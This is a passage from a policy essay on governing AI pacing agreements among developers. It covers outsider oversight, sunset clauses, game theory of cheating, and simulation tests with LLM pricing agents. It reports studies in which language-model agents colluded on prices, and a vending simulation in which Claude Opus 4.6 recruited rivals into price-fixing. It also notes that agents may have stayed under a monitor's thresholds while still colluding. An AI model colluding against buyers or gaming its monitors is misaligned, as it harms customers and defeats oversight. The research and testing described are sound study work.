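| Body | Outsiders' votes | What they see | Who pays | Who chooses them | Right of appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code advisory boards, 1933–35 | None | Draft codes and hearings | Government | Government officials | None |
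| International Labour Organization (ILO) | Workers and employers, a quarter each | Governments' reports on how they apply the rules | Member states | Governments, with the leading unions and employers' groups | They can file a complaint against a state |
| Forest Stewardship Council | Social and environmental groups, a third each | Draft standards and audit summaries | Mostly certified companies | Member organisations elect the board | Internal complaints process |
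| Large German companies | Employees hold half the supervisory board, but the chair breaks ties | Management's reports to the board | The company | Employees | They can ask a court to void a board decision |
| North Carolina dental board | One consumer out of eight | Board papers | Dentists' licence fees | The governor | No special right |

Each country sends two government delegates, one workers' delegate and one employers' delegate to the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), and each delegate votes separately. A new convention needs two-thirds of the votes. Employers hold a quarter, so they need about a sixth of the governments on their side to block one. Workers and employers therefore have real influence over the text, but governments can decline to ratify it, and the ILO has few ways to punish countries that ratify a convention and then break it. People who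 belong to neither unions nor employers' groups have no vote of their own.

**Multistakeholder standards.** The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, splits its votes equally between business, social and environmental members. Many industries set up initiatives based on the same general idea. In 2020 the research group MSI Integrity published *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, a review of 40 of them. It concluded that they had not effectively held companies to account or protected people's rights. Companies kept most of the influence, and few initiatives gave seats to the people they were supposed to protect. MSI Integrity advised governments not to treat them as a substitute for regulation. Equal votes give the other members less influence when one side provides most of the money and can threaten to leave.

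**Worker directors.** German law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 employees, and a third in many smaller ones. These directors have votes, information and a secure position, but they represent employees, not buyers or neighbours. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen all had worker directors while the companies coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks, and this didn't protect people who breathe exhaust fumes. The directors may never have heard of the arrangement, since a supervisory board deals mainly with strategy and senior appointments.

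In the 2000s, shops and salons in North Carolina began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the state's dental licensing board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists, and most members in those years earned fees from whitening. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop.

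The consumer member could have voted against the letters without changing the result. The FTC stopped the board by suing it, and in 2015 the Supreme Court rejected the board's claim that it was immune from antitrust law as a state body. The Court held that a board controlled by people who compete in the market it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not compete in the market itself.

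That rule covers state boards, so it would not automatically apply to a pacing body set up under federal law. It is still a good standard, because developers who controlled the body would have a similar conflict of interest.

### Which powers made a difference

In these cases, outsiders seem to have achieved most when they could act without the insiders' permission. Unions could strike under the codes and the FTC could sue the dental board, whereas the Consumers' Advisory Board had to persuade the officials it was criticising. However, the cases aren't a random sample, and they differ in too many ways to measure the value of each power.

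Votes alone did much less. A minority can lose every vote, but the others cannot outvote its veto over a few subjects. If members ignore the veto or a regulator fails to enforce it, outsiders with standing to sue can go to court.

Outsiders need information to use these powers well and independent money to use them at all. In the early 1980s Australia's federation of consumer groups could afford to fill only about 50 places at a time on committees that write product standards. It asked some other committees for drafts and minutes, which let it join later if something looked wrong. This inexpensive arrangement made the members of those committees behave as if it might turn up.

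### Who should sit in talks on pacing AI

Dario Amodei's proposal would bring government and outside evaluators into decisions about pacing, but its critics want very different arrangements:

- **No formal talks.** David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they thought their models were dangerous, as Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reports. He also denied that METR is independent and objected to evaluators policing companies that are not at the frontier.
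- **A wider group of rule-makers.** Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, said the rules "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.
- **Structured talks without an exemption.** Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse but still want rules for safety talks in the meantime.
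- **Public control.** Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a cabinet-level agency to police AI.

Sacks's approach would avoid a negotiated cartel, but a tacit slowdown has no written agreement for outsiders to challenge. Outsiders would be left with product-liability lawsuits, which Sacks does not want regulation to replace. Townhall makes a good case for these lawsuits, because the cost of liability depends on what a product does and so burdens a startup less than audits would. But liability gives people standing only after they have been harmed.

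A public agency would answer to voters, which is a strong reason to prefer it to a private pact, but it would also be a more valuable target for capture. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, argues that money will corrupt regulation unless a third party takes part. The government itself may also be a danger. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, warns against leaving frontier AI to the intelligence services or capricious political appointees, and wants power shared with Congress, civilian agencies and third parties. A strong agency therefore needs outsiders with their own powers as much as a private agreement does.

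A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 shows how easily a third party can become dependent on the company it watches. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model, using an independent evaluator's assessment as support. thezvi objects that the laboratory would choose the evaluator, which would probably be the government's only source of information inside the laboratory. Anthropic's head of federal affairs has acknowledged that the company is still looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping".

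The bill would also override some state laws on AI safety. Among outsiders, state governments already come closest to having the powers in Ayres and Braithwaite's model, because they have their own money, elected leaders and lawyers. Eight states have sued OpenAI, asking a court to stop further tests of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. A judge may well find that demand too broad, but the states could sue without any developer having chosen them for the role. A federal law that overrode too many state powers could remove this check.

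For the agreement between developers A, B and C, with newcomer D outside it, the powers could look like this:

| Outsider | Seat? | Information | Power | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyers' representative | Yes | Draft terms, prices and complaints from buyers | Veto over market terms | Levy that the regulator collects from members |
| Safety group | Yes | Failed tests, breaches and the regulator's response | Can sue if the regulator ignores a breach | The same levy |
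| D and other newcomers | No | Draft terms and thresholds | Can appeal against a term that shuts them out | Their own, with costs repaid if they win |
| State attorneys general | No | The regulator's file, in confidence | Can sue | State budgets |
| Developers' employees | No | What they see at work | Can report breaches confidentially, with legal protection | None needed |

Newcomers get a right to appeal instead of a seat, which keeps them out of the members' meetings. Employees of AI companies often own shares, so they gain when profits rise. Giving them a seat might in effect give the members another one, although employees' reports are very valuable.

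Choosing the groups is harder than defining their powers. Political parties could name them in their election platforms. Alternatively, every citizen could receive a voucher, and the group given the most vouchers would get the seat, though a company could campaign for a friendly group. Whatever the method, a seat-holder should publish its donors and should not depend on anyone with a large stake in a developer. Townhall says that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who both invested in Anthropic, also fund AI safety work. Several groups with the same backer shouldn't count as independent checks on Anthropic, though the funding doesn't show that they are biased. The independence rule might exclude some of the people who know most about AI's dangers, so the seat-holder should be free to consult them.

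### Delay, leaks and sharing the profit

Outsiders with seats can slow decisions down, especially if they have a veto. In 2012, employers' delegates at the ILO refused to discuss a list of serious cases because of a dispute over the right to strike, so the committee could not examine any of them. A designer can limit these delays by choosing what happens if nobody decides in time. Members could start an emergency pause at once, as under the disclosure schedule, but a market term should have no effect until the buyers' representative and the regulator have both approved it. An outsider who stalls could then delay market terms but not an emergency pause.

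Letting outsiders submit written comments instead of giving them seats would be quicker, but it would favour the agreement's members. In a study of the 1971 US freeze on wages and prices, negotiators who argued their case in person were twice as likely to get an accommodating answer as those who argued in writing. If only developers meet the regulator, only they get that advantage.

The fear of leaks is more serious. Ayres and Braithwaite want outsiders to see everything the regulator sees, but the regulator in a pacing agreement can demand training totals and release plans. Buyers' representatives would be a particular risk, because some of the largest buyers of AI, such as Microsoft, also develop it. To detect a captured regulator, outsiders only need to know which tests a developer failed, which complaints came in and what the regulator did about them. If the regulator's response looked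 wrong, a security-cleared reviewer with no ties to any developer could check the underlying records.

A regulator that wanted to hide a breach could leave it out of the file, so outsiders should receive the verifier's pass-or-fail results directly, at the same time as the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that participants sometimes need to talk in private, so long as any deal comes back to the whole group. That gives rival developers too much freedom. The regulator can meet one developer alone, but two developers should not discuss the agreement without an outsider present.

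Members may also offer outsiders a share of the profit. The three firms could give the buyers' group a large part of what they gain from the output limit, as grants, discounts or jobs. Buyers as a whole would still lose, but their representatives might gain. The 1930s codes offered workers something similar by raising minimum wages while restraining competition.

Outsiders who get board seats do not always get a share of the profits. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 change in German law that exempted some new companies from giving employees a third of board seats. They compared similar companies with and without worker directors and found that the seats had no effect on wages. Those directors were a minority and had no veto, so a stronger group might have bargained for more.

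The rules against bribing auditors, including fixed terms and a reward for reporting an offer, would also help with seat-holders. Seat-holders should accept nothing from members except the levy. The law should also let any customer sue over a market term that the buyers' representative approved, so that winning over one group does not protect the term from challenge.

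## Setting expiry dates and rules for renegotiation

Seat-holders and newcomers can challenge a bad agreement, but it continues unless somebody notices the problem and pays for the challenge. A sunset clause ends the agreement on a set date unless someone renews it, so the members have to justify it again.

That case can weaken even if the agreement was good at first. In the three-firm market, the safety measure was worth its cost when each unit caused 40 of harm, but not when each caused 5. If the harm later falls to 5 for other reasons, the incumbents will still profit from a term that keeps the fourth firm out, so they won't volunteer to end it.

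### Why a fixed end date invites cheating

Suppose the two developers in the race game know that their agreement ends after 20 quarters. In quarter 20 neither has any future cooperation to protect, so each earns more by racing. In quarter 19 both know that the other will race in quarter 20 whatever happens, so restraint gains them nothing and they race then too. The same reasoning works back to quarter 1, so both race from the start.

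Real rivals probably don't reason this strictly. In 1982 the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that cooperation can last until near the end if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other simply returns cooperation for cooperation. The practical danger is that rivals will rush in the last few quarters before the agreement expires.

Uncertainty about the end also helps. Suppose the agreement comes up for renewal every quarter, and the chance of renewal is p if nobody has cheated. A developer then weighs the next quarter's cooperation by d × p instead of d, so restraint holds if

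(dp)^L ≥ 1/3.

With d = 0.9 and a detection lag of one quarter, p must be at least 0.37. The table compares this minimum with the one for an agreement that comes up for renewal every five years. The table assumes that both developers race permanently once either one cheats or the agreement lapses.

| Time to discover cheating | Chance of renewal needed, quarterly renewal | Chance of renewal needed, five-year terms |
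| --- | --- | --- |
| One quarter | 37% | 6% |
| Four quarters | 84% | 29% |

Longer terms make restraint much easier to sustain, because each renewal is worth five more years of cooperation. But outsiders may have to live for years with an agreement nobody needs any more.

The same calculation applies to two sellers, so a short term would also weaken a price pact if the pact ended with the agreement. But a secret pact can continue after the safety agreement lapses. The sellers will still meet in the market, so their cartel has no last period. Reviewers therefore cannot use an expiry date to tell a cartel from a race-ending agreement unless they also check what has happened to prices and entry by new firms.

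### When members can forgive a breach

After a breach, the developers in the race game are supposed to race permanently and earn 1 each. Both would do better to forgive the breach and go back to earning 3, but a developer that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply. If its rival forgives after one quarter of racing, a developer that cheats gains 1 and loses 2 the next quarter, so only developers with a discount factor of at least 1/2 will comply, compared with 1/3 when racing is permanent. If the rival forgives at once, nothing deters cheating.

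In 1989, Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin defined an equilibrium as *weakly renegotiation-proof* if the players never reach a point where they would all prefer to switch to another part of the same plan. Permanent racing fails this test because both developers would rather return to restraint.

One plan that passes requires the cheater to do penance by restraining for one quarter while the other developer races, after which both restrain again. The cheater earns 0 in that quarter instead of 3, and this loss at least offsets the 1 it gained by cheating if d is at least 1/3. Under the same condition, the cheater does at least as well by accepting the penance as by delaying it. The injured developer earns 4 during the penance, so it has no reason to end it early.

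Cartels can use the same method. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, companies that sold more than their quota had to buy from members that had sold less. So a designer cannot count on forgiveness to bring down a cartel, but should still make it as easy as possible for members to abandon a market term.

Breaches of a safety term should be hard to forgive. Penance is a poor punishment here because one developer races while the other serves it, which endangers outsiders. Forfeiting a deposit punishes the cheater without anyone racing. If the deposit went to the injured rival, the rival would insist on payment but, as with fines, might make false accusations. If the deposit went to a public fund instead, the rival would lose nothing by waiving the penalty, and the cheater could pay the rival to do so. The members should therefore have no power to waive the penalty.

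One clause can treat the two kinds of term differently:

> Only the regulator may waive or reduce a penalty for breaking a listed safety term, and it must publish its reasons. A member may withdraw from any other term at any time, and no member may penalise another for breaking one.

The clause stops members from formally excusing a safety breach in return for loyalty on price. It doesn't affect a hidden cartel, which can punish its members itself, and it depends on someone having sorted the terms correctly.

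### The EU shipping exemption

Container lines often run joint services, called consortia, in which they share space on each other's ships. In 1995 the EU exempted consortia from its ban on agreements that restrict competition. The 2009 version of the exemption excluded consortia that fixed prices or divided customers, and covered only those with a market share of 30% or less. Members also had to be free to leave on no more than six months' notice, or 12 months in a highly integrated consortium. Capping the notice period protects competition by making it easy to leave, but a safety agreement needs a minimum notice period.

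The exemption had an expiry date, and the European Commission extended it in 2014 and 2020. The Commission's *Evaluation of Commission Regulation (EC) N° 906/2009* (2023) explains that officials in those reviews assumed consortia benefited customers and looked for signs that conditions had got worse. In 2019 prices were falling and service was steady, so they saw no reason to change their view.

Freight rates then rose to a record in early 2022 while service deteriorated, and officials could no longer assume that consortia brought benefits. The shipping lines submitted studies, but nobody could separate the effect of consortia from other influences on freight rates, because consortia had operated continuously across the main routes and there was little to compare them with.

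The European Commission's *Expiry of Commission Regulation (EC) No 906/2009* (2023) found too little evidence to justify extending the antitrust exemption for liner shipping consortia, and the exemption lapsed on 25 April 2024. The evidence on customer benefits was inconclusive, and officials said the consortia should not be blamed for the supply chain's weaknesses. If the exemption had been permanent, inconclusive evidence would probably have left it in place.

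The evidence was firmer that the exemption no longer served its purpose. The Commission had meant it to help smaller lines compete with the largest ones, but by 2020 it covered only 13 of 43 consortia, and each of the 13 included one of the five largest lines.

The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, objected in *ICS comment on European Commission decision not to renew Consortia Block Exemption* that the decision put the EU out of step with other jurisdictions and added to economic uncertainty. The added uncertainty was probably modest, since the shipping lines had told the Commission that antitrust rules played at most a minor part in their decisions to form consortia. The lines can still form consortia under the general rules. The lawyers Demetriou and Barrett note that the UK also let its version of the exemption lapse and pointed the lines to a general exemption.

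The expiry date eventually worked, but only after the Commission stopped assuming that the agreement was beneficial. When reviewers start from that assumption and check only whether anything has changed, outsiders have to prove that it is wrong.

### The US cybersecurity exemption

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyberattack with each other or the government. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the law was due to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress has revived it through temporary funding bills, most recently until 11 December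 2026.

The lapses had little to do with whether the law was still useful. A House committee voted unanimously in 2025 to renew it until 2035. But Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to bar the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains. The expiry date gave him leverage he would not have had over a permanent law.

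Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. That is a mild effect, though it is one person's impression.

The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the law until 2035. In December, however, Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that some lawmakers feared the bill would fail for the first time in decades, because of disputes over the Iran war and the size of the budget. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that another temporary funding bill looked inevitable. That bill could extend the law for a short time.

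A short lapse would do more damage to a pause in AI development than to threat-data sharing, which companies can stop for a few weeks and then resume. Developers that lost antitrust protection would have to stop coordinating or risk triple damages, and each could use the gap to start a training run. The body that renews a pause should therefore have no other business that its members could trade against renewal, and it should have to decide by a deadline.

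### Four kinds of sunset clause

| Design | What ends the agreement | Main strength | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed term | A date | Nobody can dispute when it ends | It ends even if the danger remains |
| Renewal by an outside body | The body declines to renew | Members cannot renew it for their own benefit | Companies may capture the body, or a dispute may paralyse it |
| Expiry tied to a safety measure | A test or condition | It can last as long as the danger does | Developers may aim at the measure instead of at safety |
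| Review with the burden of proof on members | Members fail to justify it | Inertia no longer protects them | Inconclusive evidence can end a useful agreement |

New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a fixed term of ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, although the danger remained.

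Tying expiry to a measure of safety would fit the purpose better than a fixed term, but there is little precedent for it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set out conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover early withdrawal by individual states. Finke rates a fixed term low on how accurately it tracks the risk and high on how easily states can verify that it has ended. Finke rates progress in safety research and preparedness high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability.

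The strictness of the burden of proof should depend on which mistake reduces total welfare more. In the three-firm market, keeping the safety term after the harm has fallen to 5 reduces welfare by 253 a period. Dropping it while the harm is still 40 reduces welfare by 1,872 a period, because the fourth firm enters and nobody takes the safety measure. A regulator that cared about total welfare would renew the term if it thought there was more than about a 12% chance that the harm was still high.

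The members hold most of the evidence, so they should have to produce it, but that evidence need not be conclusive for a safety term that guards against a very large harm. This allowance should not extend to market terms, because the cartel's output limit lowered total welfare even with the harm at 40.

A sensible design sets a fixed review date, when an outside body decides whether the agreement continues. Members have to show that a listed danger remains and that their terms still address it. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act comes fairly close, since approvals under it lapse unless officials renew them.

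### Who ends a pause, and on what evidence

Anthropic's June essay, which Felstead quotes, said a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The agreement between developers A, B and C needs to specify these both for A's own pause after a failed danger test and for the agreement as a whole.

A should resume work when its safeguards pass the published test. The evaluator should run the test and the regulator should confirm the result. B and C should have no vote, because they gain customers while A is paused.

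An unsafe model may pass the test by luck. If it has a 10% chance of passing each time, a developer that tests it seven times has a 52% chance of at least one pass. The developer should therefore have to document what it changed before trying again, and every attempt should count.

The length of the test matters too. Finke describes a system that outside testers attacked for 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A regulator should wait for an open test of that kind before lifting a pause over biological weapons, even though it adds some delay.

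A period without accidents is weaker evidence. During a pause nobody trains the models that caused the worry, so we learn little about what those models would do. Finke also points out that someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause incidents on purpose.

Members are poor judges of whether to extend or end the agreement as a whole. A leader may want to prolong a pause that protects its position, while a company about to overtake it may want the pause to end. The regulator should decide after hearing from the safety group and the buyers' representative. It could ask a panel of experts for advice, but only on narrow questions, such as whether a particular safeguard works. Finke notes that states may disagree with a panel about how to weigh unemployment against rogue AI, and companies may too.

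### Preventing a rush at the end

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons, and any party could end it as early as 1936 by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. Earlier that year, it had begun designing the Yamato, a battleship of nearly twice the permitted size. The design work did not break the treaty's limits, which applied to the ships a navy could have. Japan started building the Yamato in 1937.

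AI developers could do the same by buying chips, collecting data and planning a large model, ready to begin training the day after a cap expires. They could also start early and hope that nobody finds out in time.

A deposit can deter the early start. Suppose it takes four quarters to discover cheating. A developer that races through the last four quarters gains 1 in each, worth 3.4 in total at d = 0.9, and forfeits its deposit a year after it starts racing. A deposit of about 5.2, less than two quarters' profit, is enough to deter it. The regulator must hold the money for a full year after the end date, or a late cheat would get it back before anyone noticed. Racing is then unprofitable even in the last quarter, so the backward reasoning has no first step. The real deposit would have to be larger, because a cheat also keeps the lead it has built.

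Deposits don't deter lawful preparation. Finke suggests the agreement might have to restrict preparation as well, but admits this would be harder to enforce. Restricting preparation would also give the verifier a reason to look at plans for data centres, which the rules for a shared evaluator exclude.

Raising the limit in steps, as Finke also envisages, is better. For example, an equal cap of 80 units could rise to 100, 125 and then 156 at six-month intervals, with each step requiring models at the previous level to pass the danger test. A developer with enough chips for a 400-unit run could not use them all at once, so it would gain less by stockpiling. The steps would need the same antitrust protection as the cap. They should also have a final date, or members could extend them indefinitely.

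The regulator should take objections a year before the agreement expires but announce its decision only about a month before. Outsiders would have time to prepare their case, and developers would know for a shorter time that the agreement was ending. If the regulator missed its deadline, the safety terms could continue once for 60 days, as an emergency pause does, but any market terms would lapse immediately.

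### Ending a pause between states

States have no regulator above them, and a powerful state is unlikely to hand over a deposit that others could keep. Finke recommends limiting training computation for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the limit for two years or end it.

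Under that plan, a state that wanted to race could refuse every set of conditions and wait. Finke's alternative, which lets a chosen subset of states approve the conditions, would remove that veto, but states outside the subset might then refuse to join.

Finke would also allow a state to withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it, such as a country outside the agreement catching up. Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. A state that has given notice has less future cooperation to lose by cheating, so inspections should continue until the notice runs out. Four months of undetected training would be a serious head start, since Finke estimates that the United States leads China by only about seven months.

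## Testing the mechanism before use and monitoring it afterwards

An agreement's first review may come years after it starts, and by then its members may have learned to use it to fix prices. A designer can catch some faults earlier by running the mechanism in a simulated market, with software agents standing in for the members. Economists have run similar simulations for years, though mainly to find out whether pricing software colludes on its own.

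### Programs that learned to collude by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies two competing sellers whose prices are set by programs using Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each program keeps a score for each of the 15 prices it can charge, given the prices both sellers charged last time. It first picks prices at random, then raises the scores of prices that prove profitable and experiments less over time. The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of settings. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate.

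The researchers measured collusion by the profit gain

Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N),

where π is a seller's average profit once behaviour settles, π_N is its profit under ordinary competition and π_M is its profit under full collusion. The average gain was between 70% and 90% at every learning setting they tried. In the earlier pricing game, where competition pays 1 and collusion pays 3, a gain of 80% would mean earning 2.6. With three or four sellers the gain was smaller but still substantial.

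High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program that has learned badly may also overcharge. An earlier study of algorithms that choose quantities found even larger output cuts among algorithms that had no memory and ignored the future, and so could not punish anyone. To check for collusion, Calvano and colleagues took away the programs' memory, and most of the extra profit disappeared. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%, and much of that 16% could come from the short list of available prices. After a price cut, the programs punished the seller with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to the high price. A designer should copy these checks, especially forcing one agent to cut its price and watching what the others do.

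At mid-range settings, the pricing programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, which is 97 years at one price change an hour. They began raising prices much sooner, but many people reasonably doubted that real sellers would wait.

### Language models as sellers

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw the last 100 periods of prices, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit, and their instructions did not mention collusion.

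Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more units. Prices rose above the competitive level with both, but the first version brought total profits close to the monopoly level. The researchers ran the experiments in the winter of 2023–24 and report that the results also hold with GPT-5.2.

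The researchers could also test causes in a way that nobody can with human managers. Agents with the profit-focused instructions wrote more often about avoiding price wars. The researchers rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again, and it set a higher price. A designer can likewise rewind a run to the point where prices began to rise, remove the mechanism, and check whether prices still rise.

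Those agents could communicate only through their prices, but in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which AI models run vending machines, rivals can write to each other. Andon Labs, the company that built it, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had recruited three competitors into fixing prices, including $2.50 for standard items. The model had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Andon Labs thought the model probably knew it was in a simulation, so the episode is weak evidence about how it would run a real shop. But it is a good reason to let agents exchange messages when testing a safety mechanism, since real members will.

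### When language models stop colluding

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether collusion survives when sellers differ. They used an open 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek and ran each combination ten times for up to 1,000 periods.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level for two sellers |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
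| One patient agent and one that cares only about the current period | 10% |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees the other's past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |

The larger model tended to lead on price and the smaller one to follow, so a difference in ability did not protect buyers. The Q-learning program did not respond to the language model's attempts to keep prices steady.

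The figures for three to five sellers understate the markups because they use $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, as the baseline. The competitive price falls as sellers join. The paper's demand formula implies about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five, which puts the markups at about 46%, 23% and 15%. Markups still fell with more sellers, and five sellers never settled on a common price, but they weren't competing fully either.

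A pacing agreement could remove some of these obstacles to collusion. Giving members equal access to each other's data would remove the protection that unequal access provides. A long agreement could encourage a short-sighted company to plan further ahead. Any term that keeps newcomers out would also keep the number of sellers small.

Keppo and colleagues then ran a smaller check with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Two patient agents charged 57% above the competitive price. The markup was still 36% when one agent was short-sighted and 42% when only one could see past prices. These figures are rough, with five runs of each kind, but they suggest that differences between sellers may protect buyers less as models change. Using models from different companies may not help much either. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a different market and found that pairs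 of models from different companies colluded about as much as identical pairs.

### Prompted rules and enforced rules

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues simulated two firms that sell the same two products and choose how much of each to make. Firms can collude in this market by taking one product each. The researchers compared three regimes, with 90 runs of each:

- **No rules.** The agents simply pursued profit.
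- **Prompted rules.** The agents' instructions included a written ban on collusion, with no penalty.
- **Enforced rules.** A program checked public market data for warning signs, such as one firm dominating a product. It could issue a warning, then a fine of 35–100% of a round's profit, then a temporary suspension. The rules were public, and every agent received notices about its status.

| | No rules | Prompted rules | Enforced rules |
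| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Enforcement lowered the collusion score for all six combinations of models. However, the score measures how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, and the rules penalised firms on the same kinds of measures. The agents may have learned to stay below the thresholds while colluding in some other way. Total profit fell by about 16%, but the fines account for part of that, so the fall is not independent evidence of less collusion. A test should score a mechanism on something it doesn't monitor, such as what buyers gain.

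Written bans on collusion have had opposite effects on the same model. In the quantity experiment, GPT-5 mini colluded more with the ban than without it. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5 mini agents not to collude on price, patient agents cut their prices almost to cost, far below the competitive level. The games and instructions differed, so a ban that worked in one simulated market may fail in another.

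Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment by Fish and colleagues with a newer DeepSeek model and compared three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but did not remove the markup. Charging firms the damages they could expect to pay for overcharging brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a third seller that behaved randomly worked best.

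The damages follow a theory by Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. The penalty for members of a pacing agreement who fix prices should therefore grow with the overcharge.

### A paired test for a safety mechanism

These experiments measure only harmful cooperation. A pacing mechanism has to raise cooperation on safety without raising it on price, so a designer should test the same agents on both problems under the same mechanism. The race game and the pricing game suit this test because members' payoffs are the same in both. If agents behave differently in the two games, the cause must be either the mechanism or the agents' reluctance to fix prices.

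1. **Run both games with no mechanism.** This gives a baseline for each.
2. **Run both games with the mechanism.** Use the same agents, instructions and number of periods.
3. **Describe the pricing game neutrally in some runs.** Agents should see "option 1" and "option 2" while the mechanism still treats the choice as a price. Otherwise, a model trained to refuse price-fixing could make a bad mechanism look safe.
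4. **Run the two games together.** Each agent chooses a speed and a price every period, so agents can use a threat in one game to influence the other.
5. **Let some agents attack the mechanism.** Tell them to keep prices high by any means it allows, and let them exchange messages.
6. **Change the cast.** Repeat the test with other models, other wording, more members and a newcomer outside the agreement.

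The combined run can reveal the threat of withdrawal described earlier. At d = 0.9, that threat let agents keep prices high with a detection lag for price cuts of up to 15 periods, rather than 10. The designer should therefore hide price cuts for 12 periods. At that lag, prices should fall when agents play the pricing game alone. If prices stay high in the combined run, the agents have probably linked the two games.

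The table gives invented results for five designs. Each percentage is the share of runs that end with all members holding back.

| Mechanism | Safety game | Pricing game | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 30% | Baseline |
| Any contract the agents can write | 90% | 85% | Fails: it also enforces the high price |
| Prompt that tells agents not to cooperate with rivals | 5% | 10% | Fails: it ends useful cooperation too |
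| Safety terms only, with members judging breaches | 85% | 50% | Fails: members punish price cuts with false safety charges |
| Safety terms only, with an independent judge | 80% | 31% | Passes, if the combined run agrees |

Idowu and colleagues warn that heavy penalties for coordination can make agents too cautious to cooperate legitimately, as happens in the third row. That design would pass a test that measured only prices.

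Showing that the mechanism does not raise prices takes many runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the pricing game, a designer needs about 350 runs with the mechanism and 350 without. Ten runs of each would probably miss even a fairly large rise. The designer should decide in advance how big a rise is unacceptable, and should not treat a statistically insignificant difference as a pass. Hundreds of runs need not be expensive, since Garra's whole project cost about $100 in computing.

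### What simulations cannot show about firms and states

The designer chooses the payoffs in a simulation, so the simulation can't show whether a real race is a prisoner's dilemma or how dangerous the technology is.

Companies also differ from simulated agents with a single instruction. Executives worry about prison, lawsuits and their next job, and a simulated fine may be a poor substitute for those worries, so simulations could overstate collusion. But executives may also have known each other for years and can talk in private, which could make simulations understate it. Asking experienced lawyers and sales managers to attack the mechanism would help with both problems, although people behave differently when nothing real is at stake.

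Simulations are even less informative about states. Leaders answer to voters, generals or a ruling party, and nobody can reliably quantify how much they value winning a race. A language model playing a government probably imitates what people have written about governments. Such a simulation could still show that a protocol gets stuck when an inspector and a state disagree, or that a threshold is easy to game, but not that the United States or China would comply.

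Buyers in these simulated markets are usually represented only by a demand formula. They can't complain, sue or build their own model, so a simulation tests outsiders' powers only if other agents or people play those roles.

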